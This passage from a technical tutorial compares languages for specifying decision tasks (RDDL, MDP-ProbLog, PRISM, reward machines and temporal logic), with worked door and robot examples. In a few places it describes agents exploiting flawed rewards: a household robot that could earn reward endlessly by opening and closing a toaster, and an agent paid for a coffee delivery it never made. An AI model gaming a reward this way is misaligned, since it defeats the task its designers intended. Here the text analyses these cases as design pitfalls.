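A rule may refer to intermediate variables and to the next values of other state variables, so the software has to evaluate the rules in a suitable order. In the original language, authors had to number the levels of intermediate variables by hand. pyRDDLGym, now RDDL's official Python simulator, works out the order automatically. According to Taitler and colleagues, it builds a graph of which rules use which variables, then sorts it topologically so that each variable comes after everything it depends on. In the door domain, `opens` comes before `open'`.

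If the graph contains a cycle, no such order exists and the compiler raises an exception. This prevents a door's next state from depending on itself, a mistake that is possible in RLang.

The ban also excludes some sensible rules. In a row of machines, for example, each might have power at the next step only if the machine before it does. These dependencies contain no cycle, but the general rule for `power'` mentions `power'`. Sanner's slides list such recursion as a feature of RDDL2, provided the dependencies form no cycle, but pyRDDLGym's reference prohibits any rule that refers to itself.

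In *Markov Decision Processes Specified by Probabilistic Logic Programming*, Bueno, Mauá and colleagues (2016) argue that real cycles are useful too. In their marketing example, a person who has seen an advertisement buys a product with probability 0.2, and a person who trusts a buyer is persuaded with probability 0.3. If Ann and Bob trust each other, whether Ann buys depends on whether Bob does, and vice versa.

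These rules can have two solutions when read as a pair of equations. Suppose the advertisement convinces neither person, but each would buy if the other did. Then "both buy" and "neither buys" both satisfy the rules. If both people have seen the advertisement, this happens with probability 0.8² × 0.3² = 0.0576, and RDDL provides no way to choose between the solutions.

Bueno and colleagues' language, MDP-ProbLog, allows circular dependencies. It extends ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language. The semantics first draws every random fact independently, such as "the advertisement convinces Ann" and "Ann would follow someone she trusts". It then derives only what follows from those facts without circular support, so neither person buys in the ambiguous case. Ann buys if the advertisement convinces her, or if it convinces Bob and she follows him. Her probability of buying is 0.2 +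 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.248.

The reward is 5 for each buyer, and marketing costs 0.75 per person. Marketing to both people for one step gives an expected reward of 10 × 0.248 − 1.5 = 0.98, compared with 0.5 if they didn't trust each other.

An RDDL author can reproduce this result by splitting the purchase into rounds, with intermediate variables for who buys because of the advertisement and who then follows. Two people need one round of following, but a chain of ten may need nine. The domain would therefore have to change with the size of the network, which would lose much of the benefit of general rules.

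The program printed in the MDP-ProbLog article doesn't match the article's formula. In the program, marketing from an earlier step keeps its effect with probability 0.5, but the fact that decides this doesn't name a person, so one draw applies to everyone. If Ann and Bob both saw earlier marketing, its effect lasts for both or for neither, each with probability 0.5. The formula multiplies separate probabilities for each person, which would give each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25.

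The solver was also slow. It took 0.8 seconds on a problem with 16 states and 5 actions, and almost ten minutes on one with 256 states and 16 actions.

### What the software can check, and when

Some mistakes are visible in the text of an RDDL file. Others appear only when a simulation reaches the wrong state:

| Mistake | What the software needs to detect it |
|---|---|
| Rules depend on each other in a cycle | the text |
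| A `switch` omits a case and has no default | the text |
| An action breaks a precondition | a simulation in which the agent tries that action |
| A state breaks an invariant | a simulation that reaches that state |
| A state-dependent parameter is invalid | a simulation that computes the parameter |

Sanner's Mars rover example contains a mistake of the last kind. The rover's new position is its old position plus `xMove` plus random noise, whose variance is a constant times `xMove`. When the rover moves left, `xMove` is negative, so the variance is also negative, assuming the constant is positive, and no such distribution exists. The rule for elapsed time uses the absolute value of `xMove`, so the rover is clearly meant to move both ways, but a test in which it only moved right would not reveal the mistake.

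Invariants have the same weakness. pyRDDLGym checks them only in the initial state and in each state that a simulation reaches. If an elevator ends up on two floors at once in one episode out of a thousand, a test of 100 episodes will miss the error about 90% of the time. A model checker can examine every reachable state.

The result of a violation depends on the software version and settings. According to Taitler and colleagues, a broken invariant raises an exception and the episode should not be used for learning. According to pyRDDLGym's *Getting Started*, the evaluation function raises no error by default, and the violation appears in the `truncated` field. Learning programs normally use that field for episodes that ran out of time, so they may treat a design error as an ordinary time limit.

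Invariants can also conflict with the termination block. In Taitler and colleagues' listing of the Cart-pole domain, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The episode ends when the pole's angle passes a limit, and an invariant requires the angle to stay within the same limit. Passing the limit therefore both ends the episode normally and violates the invariant. The listing works as intended only if the software tests for termination first and skips the invariants in terminal states. An author can avoid the problem by using invariants only to rule out states that should never occur.

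Some errors leave no trace at all. The language reference warns authors to put parentheses around every sum or other aggregation, because without them the parser can silently compile a different expression. Consider this reward, which gives 1 for each open door and a penalty of 5 if an alarm sounds:

```
reward = sum_{?d: door} [open(?d)] - 5 * alarm;
```

If the parser extended the sum to the end of the line, it would subtract the penalty once for each door. With ten doors, three of them open and the alarm sounding, the reward would be 3 − 50 = −47 instead of 3 − 5 = −2. The file would look right, the MDP would be valid, and no check in the table would fail. A simple precaution is to compute the reward by hand for a few states and compare it with the simulator's output.

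### From description to learning environment

To build a learning environment, pyRDDLGym instantiates every rule for the objects in the instance. At each step, it fills in default values for any actions the agent didn't specify, evaluates the rules in order and returns the new state and the reward. Changing a constant in the instance changes the environment, so the same Cart-pole domain can run with the Moon's gravity.

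The conversion loses part of the description because Gymnasium, the current version of the Gym interface, can express simple bounds on each action but not relations between actions. In pyRDDLGym's worked example with two elevators, a random agent tries to open and close the same door at once. With precondition enforcement switched on, this stops the simulation with an error. The example then fixes the agent by drawing random actions until one satisfies the precondition.

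Precondition enforcement is off by default. Taitler and colleagues describe the software issuing a warning and then replacing the illegal action with its default value, and they advise domain authors to also handle illegal actions in the CPFs. The door domain does this, so pushing an open door has no effect even if the software ignores the precondition.

The objective can also change. The documentation's short loop for running an episode adds up raw rewards, but the `evaluate` function, offered as a shortcut, discounts them. For a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.9, the loop gives 100 and the function gives about 10.

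Planners can use the RDDL file directly. JaxPlan, which comes with pyRDDLGym, improves a plan by following gradients, so it replaces yes-or-no conditions with smooth approximations. It turns "if c then a else b" into c × a + (1 − c) × b, and it replaces a > b with a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as a passes b, with its steepness controlled by a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a Cart-pole angle of 0.21, just over the limit of 0.2094, gives the condition "angle > limit" a value of about 0.51 instead of 1. JaxPlan therefore plans for a slightly different task from the one in the file.

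### The 2023 competition and recent work

The 2023 planning competition ran on pyRDDLGym and was open to both learning agents and planners. Earlier RDDL competitions had used only discrete problems. *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track* announced a shift to continuous and mixed discrete-continuous problems, including controlling drones, reservoirs and a racing car.

A record 29 competitors registered, but only four teams passed the trial run, three with reinforcement learning and one with a planner. Only the planner, DiSProD, produced a final submission that the organisers could score. It won 18 of the 40 problems, counting ties, while two versions of JaxPlan won 15 and 10. Planners could use the structure in the RDDL files, such as which rooms exchange heat, but the learning methods could not. Because no learning entry could be scored, the results don't measure how much this helped.

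*Vejde* (2025) gives learning agents some of this structure through a neural network that operates on a graph of objects and their relations. It trains one agent for each RDDL domain, and that agent can handle instances with different numbers of objects. The tests covered eight competition domains, including Elevators, but excluded the wildfire domain because its `put_out` action has two parameters. The tests also disallowed simultaneous actions, one of RDDL's main advantages, so that a standard network could run on every instance. The code connecting the method to pyRDDLGym came out in June 2026 as *pyRDDLGym Extension for the Vejde Library*.

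*Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2026) uses RDDL for a simulated household robot. A language model predicts which tasks a person will want next, and the PROST planner chooses actions for the current task and the next one together. The RDDL rules treat the person's behaviour as an outside event, so the robot can fetch a fragile glass itself or keep a mop nearby in case the person drops the glass.

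The probabilities for the person come from ten simulated trials per task. For making toast, the person walks to the kitchen with probability 0.8, picks up the bread there with probability 0.625 and then puts it in the toaster with probability 0.6. These figures match counts of 8 out of 10, 5 out of 8 and 3 out of 5. The last estimate has a standard error of about 0.22, so the true probability could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. Later trials refine the estimates, but the RDDL file would show only the probability, not the number of trials used to estimate it.

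The simplified reward for this task gives the robot 100 when the food is in the right place, 5 for opening an appliance and 5 for closing one. As printed, it lets the robot collect 5 per step endlessly by opening and closing the toaster, just as an agent rewarded for opening a door can keep shutting and reopening it. Every robot action also carries a penalty, and the loop yields a net gain whenever that penalty is below 5.

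## PRISM: guarded commands and computed answers about a task

An RDDL simulator checks an invariant only in the states its simulations reach. PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, so it finds every state the task can reach from the start and computes answers that cover all of them. To check that an elevator is never on two floors at once, an author can label the states where it is and ask `A [ G !"two_floors" ]`, which means that the label never holds on any path. If the answer is false, PRISM produces a path to a labeled state, however rare that path is.

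Computing answers requires a finite model. A PRISM variable is normally a Boolean or an integer with a stated range. Queries use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Temporal logic can also define rewards.

### The door in PRISM

Suppose the agent can now kick the door as well as push it. A push still opens the door with probability 0.8 and otherwise does nothing, so the agent can try again. A kick opens it with probability 0.95 and otherwise breaks it for good.

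```
mdp
module door
  d : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 closed, 1 open, 2 broken
  [push] d=0 -> 0.8:(d'=1) + 0.2:true;
  [kick] d=0 -> 0.95:(d'=1) + 0.05:(d'=2);
  [done] d>0 -> true;
endmodule

label "open" = d=1;

rewards "actions"
  [push] true : 1;
  [kick] true : 1;
endrewards
rewards "opening"
  [push] true : 0.8;
  [kick] true : 0.95;
endrewards
```

Each line with an arrow is a guarded command. The action's name is in square brackets, the condition before the arrow is the guard, and the possible updates follow with their probabilities. As in PPDDL, a variable that an update doesn't mention keeps its value, and the update `true` changes nothing.

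Expressions on the right-hand side use the values from before the step. PRISM's *Commands* gives an example in which one update sets `x1` to 2 and `x2` to `x1`, and `x2` receives the old value of `x1`. An author therefore can't make the mail depend on whether the robot has just spilled its coffee, as RLang allows, and has to list the joint outcomes:

```
[leave] coffee & mail ->
    0.15:(coffee'=false)&(mail'=false)
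  + 0.15:(coffee'=false)
  + 0.7:true;
```

### From commands to choices

To build the MDP, PRISM starts from the initial state and finds every command whose guard holds there. Each of these commands becomes one choice, consisting of an action name and a probability distribution over next states. PRISM then does the same for each new state it reaches. In PRISM's lecture slides, the transition function maps each state to a set of action-distribution pairs.

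If every command enabled in a state has a different action name, this is the ordinary T(s, a, s′). But two enabled commands may share a name. Suppose an author adds a command for a rusty door:

```
[push] d=0 & rusty -> 0.5:(d'=1) + 0.5:true;
```

In a rusty state both guards hold, so the agent has two choices called `push`, which succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. The author probably meant the second rule as an exception to the first, but a query for the highest probability of opening the door within one push will use 0.8, as if the agent could choose whether rust matters. According to PRISM, such a model is technically a probabilistic automaton, not an MDP, but the software accepts it. Adding `& !rusty` to the first guard fixes the model.

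Events outside the agent's control raise the same difficulty. If the author writes the wind as a separate command that may shut an open door, the wind becomes another choice, and a strategy that maximises the chance of the door staying open will never select it. The author has to put the wind's effects into the outcomes of the agent's actions, as in PPDDL.

If the first line of the file were `dtmc` instead of `mdp`, the file would describe a discrete-time Markov chain, which has probabilities but no decisions, and PRISM would pick uniformly among the enabled commands. At each step, the closed door would open with probability 0.875, break with probability 0.025 and otherwise stay closed. It would eventually open with probability 0.875 / 0.9, about 0.972, which differs from the result of always pushing and from that of always kicking.

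### Modules and shared actions

Larger models consist of several modules. Each module can read every variable but can write only its own local variables and global variables. Modules with different action names move one at a time, and the agent chooses which. Modules that share an action name perform that action together, and only when every module's guard holds. Their probabilities multiply. In an example from PRISM's *Composition and synchronisation*, two processes succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, so both succeed with probability 0.72.

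A second door needs one line, which copies the first module under new names:

```
module door2 = door [ d=d2, push=push2, kick=kick2 ]
endmodule
```

The agent can now work on either door, and it can open both with probability 1 by pushing. If the author renames the variable but forgets to rename the actions, a push applies to both doors at once and is possible only while both are closed. It opens both with probability 0.64, exactly one with probability 0.32 and neither with probability 0.04. Once one door is open and the other closed, no command is enabled and the agent is stuck. The agent's best choice is to kick while both are closed, which opens both with probability 0.95², or about 0.90.

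Even with the correct renaming, the reward structure `actions` lists only `push` and `kick`, so it doesn't count actions on the second door. Opening both doors takes 2.5 actions on average, but PRISM would report 1.25 until the author added `push2` and `kick2` to the list.

### Bad sums, values out of range and deadlocks

By default, PRISM checks that the probabilities in each command lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Deleting `+ 0.2:true` from the push command therefore causes an error, unlike in RLang or PPDDL. The check allows for rounding with a default tolerance of 0.00001, so three outcomes with probability 0.333333 each would pass, but three with 0.33 would fail. The `-noprobchecks` option turns the check off, though the manual strongly advises against using it.

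Writing out the missing 0.2 as an update that changes nothing can trigger a warning. Goldman (2025), in *PRISM update doesn't do anything warning*, reported that PRISM issues this warning even when the model's author intends the update to have no effect. Such warnings are harmless, but a long list of them could hide an important one.

An update that takes a variable outside its range also shows up as an incorrect probability sum. Kuppam (2015), in *ERROR:Probabilities sum to less than one*, asked PRISM's user group about a model with the update `outcome2' = 1 - outcome1`. Both variables range from 0 to 2, so the update would set `outcome2` to −1 if `outcome1` were 2. PRISM reported that the command's probabilities summed to 0 in some states and suggested a stronger guard. The same failure occurs in RLang's Lava-Gap, where moving off the edge of the grid leaves a row of zeros. In Kuppam's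 model, `outcome1` starts at 0 and is only set to 0 or 1, so the check rejected the command because of a combination of values that could never occur.

The two usual repairs describe different tasks. Writing `(x'=min(x+1,6))` lets the agent walk into the wall and stay where it is. Adding `x<6` to the guard removes the move from the agent's options at the edge.

A reachable state with no enabled command is a deadlock. By default, as PRISM's *Loading And Building A Model* explains, the software adds a self-loop with probability 1 and prints a warning; with the switch `-nofixdl` it reports an error instead. The self-loop is often what the modeler wants. Without the `done` command, for example, the states in which the door is open or broken would be deadlocks, and the added self-loops would leave every answer about the door unchanged. In the two-door model with the forgotten renaming, however,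 the warning may be the only sign of the mistake. The query `E [ F "deadlock" ]` then gives a path to the deadlock.

### Reward structures

A PRISM file can contain several named reward structures, and each query refers to one by name. The door file has one that counts actions and one that rewards opening the door, so the author doesn't have to decide in advance how many actions an open door is worth.

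PRISM's *Costs and rewards* describes two kinds of reward item. A state reward, such as `d=0 : 1`, applies in every state that meets the condition. A transition reward, such as `[push] true : 0.8`, applies when the agent takes the named action. If several items match, PRISM adds their values, as RLang does. The item `[] true : 1` covers only commands without a name, not every action, so it would never apply in the door file.

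Transition rewards depend on the state before the action and on the action's name, but not on the outcome. They therefore have the shorter form R(s, a), so the `opening` structure contains the averages 0.8 and 0.95 instead of a reward of 1 for success. To give the exact reward, an author can add a one-step "just opened" state with a state reward of 1. The agent then receives the reward one step later, which multiplies every discounted return by γ. The ranking of policies stays the same, but a value of 0.976 becomes 0.878 when γ is 0.9.

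Rewards must also be non-negative in every query that accumulates them, so the Lava-Gap task's rewards of −1 for lava and 1 for the goal can't go in a single reward structure. The author could put the penalty in a separate structure and limit it, or add 1 to every reward. Adding 1 is safe in a discounted task that never ends, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount, 1 / (1 − γ). In a task that ends at the goal, it would reward the agent for taking longer.

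### Queries about the best policy

In PRISM's notation, `F "open"` means that the door is eventually open. `Pmax=?` is the query for the highest probability any policy can achieve, and `R{"actions"}min=?` is the query for the lowest expected total in the `actions` reward structure. `C` means that reward accumulates without a stopping point.

| Query | Answer | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| `Pmax=? [ F "open" ]` | 1 | keep pushing |
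| `R{"actions"}min=? [ F "open" ]` | 1.25 | keep pushing |
| `Pmax=? [ F<=2 "open" ]` | 0.99 | push, then kick if the door is still closed |
| `R{"opening"}max=? [ C{discount=0.9} ]` | 0.976 | keep pushing |
| `R{"opening"}max=? [ C{discount=0.5} ]` | 0.95 | kick |

The first answer is 1 because an agent that keeps pushing is certain to open the door eventually. If N is the expected number of pushes, then N = 1 + 0.2N, so N = 1.25.

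A limit of two steps changes the plan. With one step left, a kick is better than a push, because breaking the door can no longer ruin a later attempt. With two steps left, pushing first and kicking only if the push fails succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99, compared with 0.96 for two pushes. The action depends on the time left as well as on the door, so the policy PRISM generates for such a query includes a memory value.

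The last two rows show the effect of the discount factor γ, which is part of the query, not the model. Pushing has value 0.8 / (1 − 0.2γ), and kicking has value 0.95 whatever γ is. The two are equal when γ = 0.15 / 0.19, or about 0.79. Below that, the best policy is to kick, risking breaking the door to avoid a short delay. Someone who set γ to 0.7 only to speed up learning would therefore make kicking the best policy without meaning to.

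A query with a bound is true only if the bound holds under every policy. `P>=0.95 [ F "open" ]` is true of this model because even the worst policy, an immediate kick, succeeds with probability 0.95. Adding a `wait` action would make the query false, because the agent could then wait forever.

Queries can also combine objectives, and these ask whether some policy meets them together. For example:

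```
multi(R{"actions"}min=? [ C ], P>=0.99 [ F "open" ])
```

This query computes the fewest expected actions among policies that open the door with probability at least 0.99. Kicking immediately takes one action but succeeds with probability below 0.99. Pushing once and then kicking if the push fails succeeds with probability exactly 0.99 and takes 1.2 actions on average, slightly fewer than pushing until the door opens.

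### When the goal may never be reached

The expected reward accumulated on the way to a goal depends on the convention for paths that never reach it. PRISM defines this expected reward as infinite if the probability of reaching the goal is below 1.

The convention is sensible for a quantity to be minimised, such as time. An agent that breaks the door waits forever for it to open, so kicking takes infinitely long on average, and the query correctly selects pushing. But the convention treats every risk of failure alike, however small. A policy that takes two steps and fails once in a billion attempts ranks below one that takes a million steps and never fails. If every push also had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the door, every policy would have an infinite expected time and the query could not rank them.

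The maximising query `R{"opening"}max=? [ F "open" ]` has an infinite answer, although no policy can collect more than 1 on average. Kicking may leave the door closed forever, so by the convention its reward up to the goal is infinite, which makes the maximum infinite. Changing the goal to `d>0`, which includes the broken door, gives the sensible answer of 1, as does using the total reward `C`, which has no goal.

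### Checking a policy that an agent has learned

The queries above find a best policy, but a reader may want to know about a policy that already exists, such as one from a learning algorithm. Fixing the policy removes the decisions from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain with the transition probabilities

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(s, a) T(s, a, s′).

PRISM can then compute the probability of any stated event under that policy.

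Suppose a Q-learner trained with γ = 0.5 has learned to kick. Its average return is 0.95, the highest possible for its objective, so its training curve would not suggest a problem. On the Markov chain, `P=? [ F "open" ]` also gives 0.95, which means the agent breaks one door in twenty. Patient pushing always opens the door, so the discount factor is at fault, and more training would not help.

The check also works for an agent that explores. If another agent prefers to push but acts at random 10% of the time, it kicks with probability 0.05. At each step the door opens with probability 0.8075, breaks with probability 0.0025 and stays closed with probability 0.19. The agent therefore breaks 0.0025 / 0.81, or about 0.3%, of the doors it tries to open.

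When the policy is a neural network, a separate program has to build the chain. The program starts at the initial state, runs the network to get the action, adds every next state that has positive probability, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. PRISM can then import the transitions from a text file. The chain contains only the states that the policy can reach, which may be a small part of the MDP. With ten doors that can each be closed, open or broken, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. An agent that always pushes the first closed door can reach only 11 of them, one for each number of open doors. A network with its own memory is harder to check, because the memory becomes part of the state.

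PRISM can also export the policies it generates itself, either as a list of states and actions or as the resulting Markov chain. A test option recomputes each answer on the chain to confirm that the policy achieves it. The test reports a policy as unsupported if several choices in a state share an action name, as with the rusty door.

If the chain is too large to build, PRISM can estimate a probability from simulated runs. One of its methods uses ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs to get an estimate within ε of the true value, except with probability δ. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 runs. To measure a failure rate of one in ten thousand, an author might want an error of at most 0.0001, which takes about 184 million runs. This method suits a fixed policy. On an MDP, PRISM makes every decision at random and prints a warning, so it would estimate 0.972 for the door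 instead of the maximum of 1.

### How large a model can be

PRISM's FAQ gives 10⁷ to 10⁸ states as the normal limit for the default method on a typical PC. For some very regular models, a method that stores the whole model as a compressed decision diagram has handled 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹. Each door has three states, so the normal limit allows about 15 or 16 doors, and 10¹¹ states would allow only 23. The map in RLang's two-dimensional Minecraft task has about 10¹³⁴ possible combinations of entries. Only reachable states count, but no plausible restriction would reduce that number enough for PRISM to handle.

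Continuous tasks must be rounded to a finite set of states before PRISM can analyze them. Cart-pole has four state variables, and rounding each to one of 100 values gives 10⁸ states. PRISM's answers apply to the rounded task, so a property that holds there may fail in the original.

Storm, another probabilistic model checker, reads both PRISM files and JANI, a format for exchanging models between tools. PRISM can export a finished model in one of Storm's own formats, so a user can run the same task through both checkers and compare the results. umaudemc's *Probabilistic model checking* describes a command that can use either one for its calculations.

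### Numerical error and model error

PRISM's default method for MDPs, value iteration, repeatedly updates each state's value until the values change very little. A small change doesn't always mean the answer is close. If each push opens a door with probability 0.001, jams it with probability 0.001 and otherwise does nothing, the true probability that it eventually opens is 0.5. With the default threshold, a relative change of one in a million, value iteration would stop at about 0.49975, a relative error 500 times the threshold. PRISM labels the error bound for this method as an estimate. Another method, interval iteration, approaches the answer from above and below and gives a guaranteed bound. For small models, PRISM also has an exact method that returns fractions.

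Errors in the model can be much larger, and no numerical method will reveal them. The recommendation to keep pushing depends on the assumption that a failed push does no damage. Let j be the probability that a push jams the door for good, with the chance of success still 0.8. Repeated pushing then eventually opens the door with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + j). If j is more than about 0.042, this falls below 0.95 and kicking becomes the better policy. An author who observed 20 failed pushes in 100 but didn't check whether any of them jammed the door could end up recommending the wrong action.

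PRISM has two features that help when the author knows which number is uncertain. The author can leave a probability as a named parameter, and PRISM returns the answer as a formula, in this case 0.8 / (0.8 + j). The author can also give a range. In an example from the manual, a robot's fast route succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and its slow route with probability 0.8. The robot should take the slow route if the fast route's probability is assumed to be 0.7, the worst case, and the fast route if it is assumed to be 0.9, the best case, so its probability of success is 0.8 in the worst case and 0.9 in the best.

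Ranges would suit the household robot in the previous section, whose estimate for the toaster rested on only five trials. In PRISM the author could write `[0.4,0.8]` to show how uncertain that estimate was. However, a range covers only the outcomes that the author has listed. If the door's model contains no jammed state, PRISM will still report that pushing always works.

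## Reward machines and temporal logic: rewards that depend on history

Temporal logic, the notation of PRISM's queries, can also define rewards that depend on what happened earlier.

The coffee robot in the PPDDL section had a state variable for whether it was holding coffee. Suppose instead that the state contains only the agent's position in a corridor of three squares, with a coffee machine on the left, a hall in the middle and an office on the right. The agent starts in the hall and can move left or right. It should receive a reward of 1 for entering the office only if it has already visited the coffee machine.

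No reward function on positions can express this task. A step from the hall into the office is always the same triple (hall, right, office), but R would have to be 0 for that triple before the agent has fetched coffee and 1 afterwards.

Policies based on position alone have the same problem, because the agent should go left from the hall at first and right later. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that remembers whether it has fetched coffee collects the reward on its third step, for a return of 0.81. Without that memory, its best policy is to choose left or right with equal probability whenever it is in the hall, which gives an expected return of about 0.57.

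An author could add the missing variable by hand. Reward machines and temporal logic let software derive it from a description of the task.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that reads facts about each step and outputs rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by these parts:

- U is a finite set of memory states, one of which, u₀, is the starting state.
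- F is a set of terminal states, where the task ends. It can be empty.
- δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next memory state, where σ is the set of facts that hold at this step.
- δᵣ(u) gives the reward function for steps that begin in memory state u. In a "simple" reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is just a number.

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) supplies σ. In the corridor it returns {coffee} when the agent arrives at the machine, {office} when it arrives at the office and the empty set when it arrives in the hall. The machine for the coffee task has two memory states and one terminal state:

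| Memory state | Fact | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | no coffee | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee fetched) | office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | no office | u₁ | 0 |

A machine with one memory state can express any Markov reward. Machines with more states can distinguish between histories whenever a finite set of regular expressions can. For example, a machine for patrolling four locations needs four states and no terminal state, and gives a reward of 1 for each completed lap. A machine can count up to any fixed limit, but counting without a limit would take infinitely many states.

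### The product MDP

The rewards are Markov again if the agent's state includes the memory state. The product MDP has pairs (s, u) as its states, and each step works as follows:

1. The agent takes action a, and the environment moves from s to s′ with its usual probability T(s, a, s′).
2. The labelling function computes σ = L(s, a, s′).
3. The memory moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, σ), and the agent receives the reward that the machine specifies.

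The transition function is therefore

T′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = T(s, a, s′) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

For the corridor, the steps that matter are:

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (hall, u₀) | right | (office, u₀) | 0 |
| (hall, u₀) | left | (coffee machine, u₁) | 0 |
| (coffee machine, u₁) | right | (hall, u₁) | 0 |
| (hall, u₁) | right | (office, end) | 1 |

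The step from the hall to the office now appears twice, with different rewards. Each row has probability 1. If moves failed one time in ten, these probabilities would be 0.9, because the machine adds no randomness.

Three positions and three memory states make nine pairs, but the agent can reach only five of them. Four, shown in the table, occur before the task ends: (hall, u₀), (office, u₀), (coffee machine, u₁) and (hall, u₁). The task ends at the fifth, (office, end). The agent can never be at the coffee machine in u₀, for example, because arriving there changes the memory.

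A learner with access to the reward machine can learn more from each step. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) keep a separate Q-function for every memory state, 13 in all for three office tasks. After each real step, their algorithm works out the reward and next memory state that would have followed from each memory state, then updates all 13 Q-functions. An agent that enters the office without coffee therefore also learns how to get there with coffee. With tabular Q-functions, this method converges to an optimal policy for the whole task, which the RLang options described earlier don't guarantee.

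### When a reward machine is well-defined

In every non-terminal memory state, exactly one edge must match each possible set of facts. If no edge matches, the next memory state is undefined, and if more than one matches, the transition is ambiguous.

Suppose the agent must also avoid breaking decorations, and u₁ has one edge for "office" with reward 1 and another for "decoration" with reward 0. Both edges match if the office square contains a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues resolve this case differently in two papers. In the 2018 paper, the office edge takes precedence, so the agent gets its reward even if it breaks a decoration as it enters the office. In the 2020 paper, the office edge also requires that no decoration breaks. The two machines give the same rewards on the papers' map, because no square there has both labels, but they could favour different routes on another map.

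A program can check this condition without any information about the environment. The office task has eight facts, so the program has 2⁸ = 256 sets of facts to try in each memory state.

The labelling function also has to be correct, which can't be checked by reading the reward machine. Suppose the function wrongly outputs "coffee" one square before the coffee machine. The agent can then turn back early, saving two steps, and collect the reward without delivering any coffee. The product MDP is still valid, and with γ = 0.9 the agent's return is 23% higher than for a real delivery. The risk is greater when the labelling function is a neural network trained to recognise coffee.

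The reward machine reads its first facts after the first action, so an agent that starts at the coffee machine doesn't get credit for being there. The missing primes in RLang's Lava-Gap program cause the same kind of one-step shift.

### Linear temporal logic

Drawing a machine by hand is tedious for long tasks. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes histories in a single formula, built from facts, the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and operators for time:

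- X φ means that φ holds at the next step.
- F φ means that φ holds at some step from now on ("eventually").
- G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on ("always").
- φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it ("until").

The coffee task is F(coffee ∧ F office). The operator F includes the present step, so if the coffee machine stood inside the office, a single visit to the machine would satisfy the formula. F(coffee ∧ X F office) requires the agent to be in the office at a later step.

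How long a prohibition lasts depends on the temporal operator. Adding "∧ G ¬vase" forbids breaking a vase even after the delivery, while "until" lifts the ban once its goal is reached. In an example from *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, an agent must avoid blue squares until it reaches a red one and then go to a green one. The agent walks around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to reach green, which a reader who took blue squares to be dangerous would not expect.

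LTL formulas normally describe infinite histories, but training episodes end, so some researchers use a version for finite histories, called LTLf. The same formula can have a different meaning in LTLf. On an infinite history, G F office means that the agent keeps returning to the office forever. On a finite history, it is true exactly when the agent is in the office at the last step, because no later step remains on which "eventually" could come true. An author who uses this formula to specify a patrol in a tool for finite episodes therefore only requires the agent to end in the office.

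Software can turn an LTLf formula into a finite automaton, which serves as a reward machine that gives a reward when it reaches an accepting state. Formulas about infinite histories need a different acceptance rule because there is no last step. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a history that visits accepting states infinitely often. The paper's printed condition has a union sign where it needs an intersection, so as written it accepts every history. Some of the automaton's moves don't depend on any fact, and these become extra actions for the agent in the product MDP. For F G office, the agent uses such an action to declare that it will stay in the office from now on.

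### Three groundings for a formula

A formula is true or false of a single history, but a policy can produce many histories. The most direct grounding is the satisfaction probability, the chance that the policy produces a history that makes the formula true. PRISM computes this probability for queries such as `Pmax=?`. For the coffee task, it equals the reward machine's undiscounted expected return.

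Satisfaction probability does not measure speed. A policy that patrols four rooms once an hour and one that patrols them once a year both satisfy "visit each room infinitely often" with probability 1. The reward machine for patrolling gives a reward for each lap, so with discounting the faster policy has a higher return.

Michael Littman and colleagues designed geometric LTL, or GLTL, to combine features of rewards and logic. They argue that a penalty for bad states has to change whenever the environment does. In their example, an agent wants to reach a goal without entering a bad state. Action a₁ always takes the agent through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ avoids bad states with probability 1 − p but otherwise traps the agent in one forever. Since a₁ never succeeds, a₂ is the right choice for any p below 1.

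Let the reward for the goal be 1, the penalty for each step in a bad state r, and γ = 0.8. The trap then costs r / (1 − 0.8) = 5r in total, and a₂ has the higher return only if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

When p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes a₂ the better choice. When p is 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty makes a₂ better than a₁. Raising the penalty then makes a₂ worse relative to a₁, because the agent incurs it once under a₁ but possibly forever under a₂.

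The impossibility depends on penalizing every step in a bad state. If a reward function R(s, a, s′) penalized only entering a bad state from outside, a₂ would be the better choice whenever the penalty r exceeded 0.8p / (1 − p), which is about 0.34 for p = 0.3. But this threshold rises to 7.2 for p = 0.9, so whoever sets the penalty would still need to know something about the environment. Penalizing only entry also fails in tasks where the agent can leave a bad state and come back, unless a memory state records the first visit.

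In GLTL, each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. "Eventually" fails if it expires before its condition comes true, and "always" succeeds if it expires before a violation. The formula "not bad until goal" then favours a₂ for every p below 1. The software builds a small MDP for the formula, whose transitions include random expiry, and combines it with the environment. For the task with red, green and blue squares, this increases the number of states from the grid's 25 to 98.

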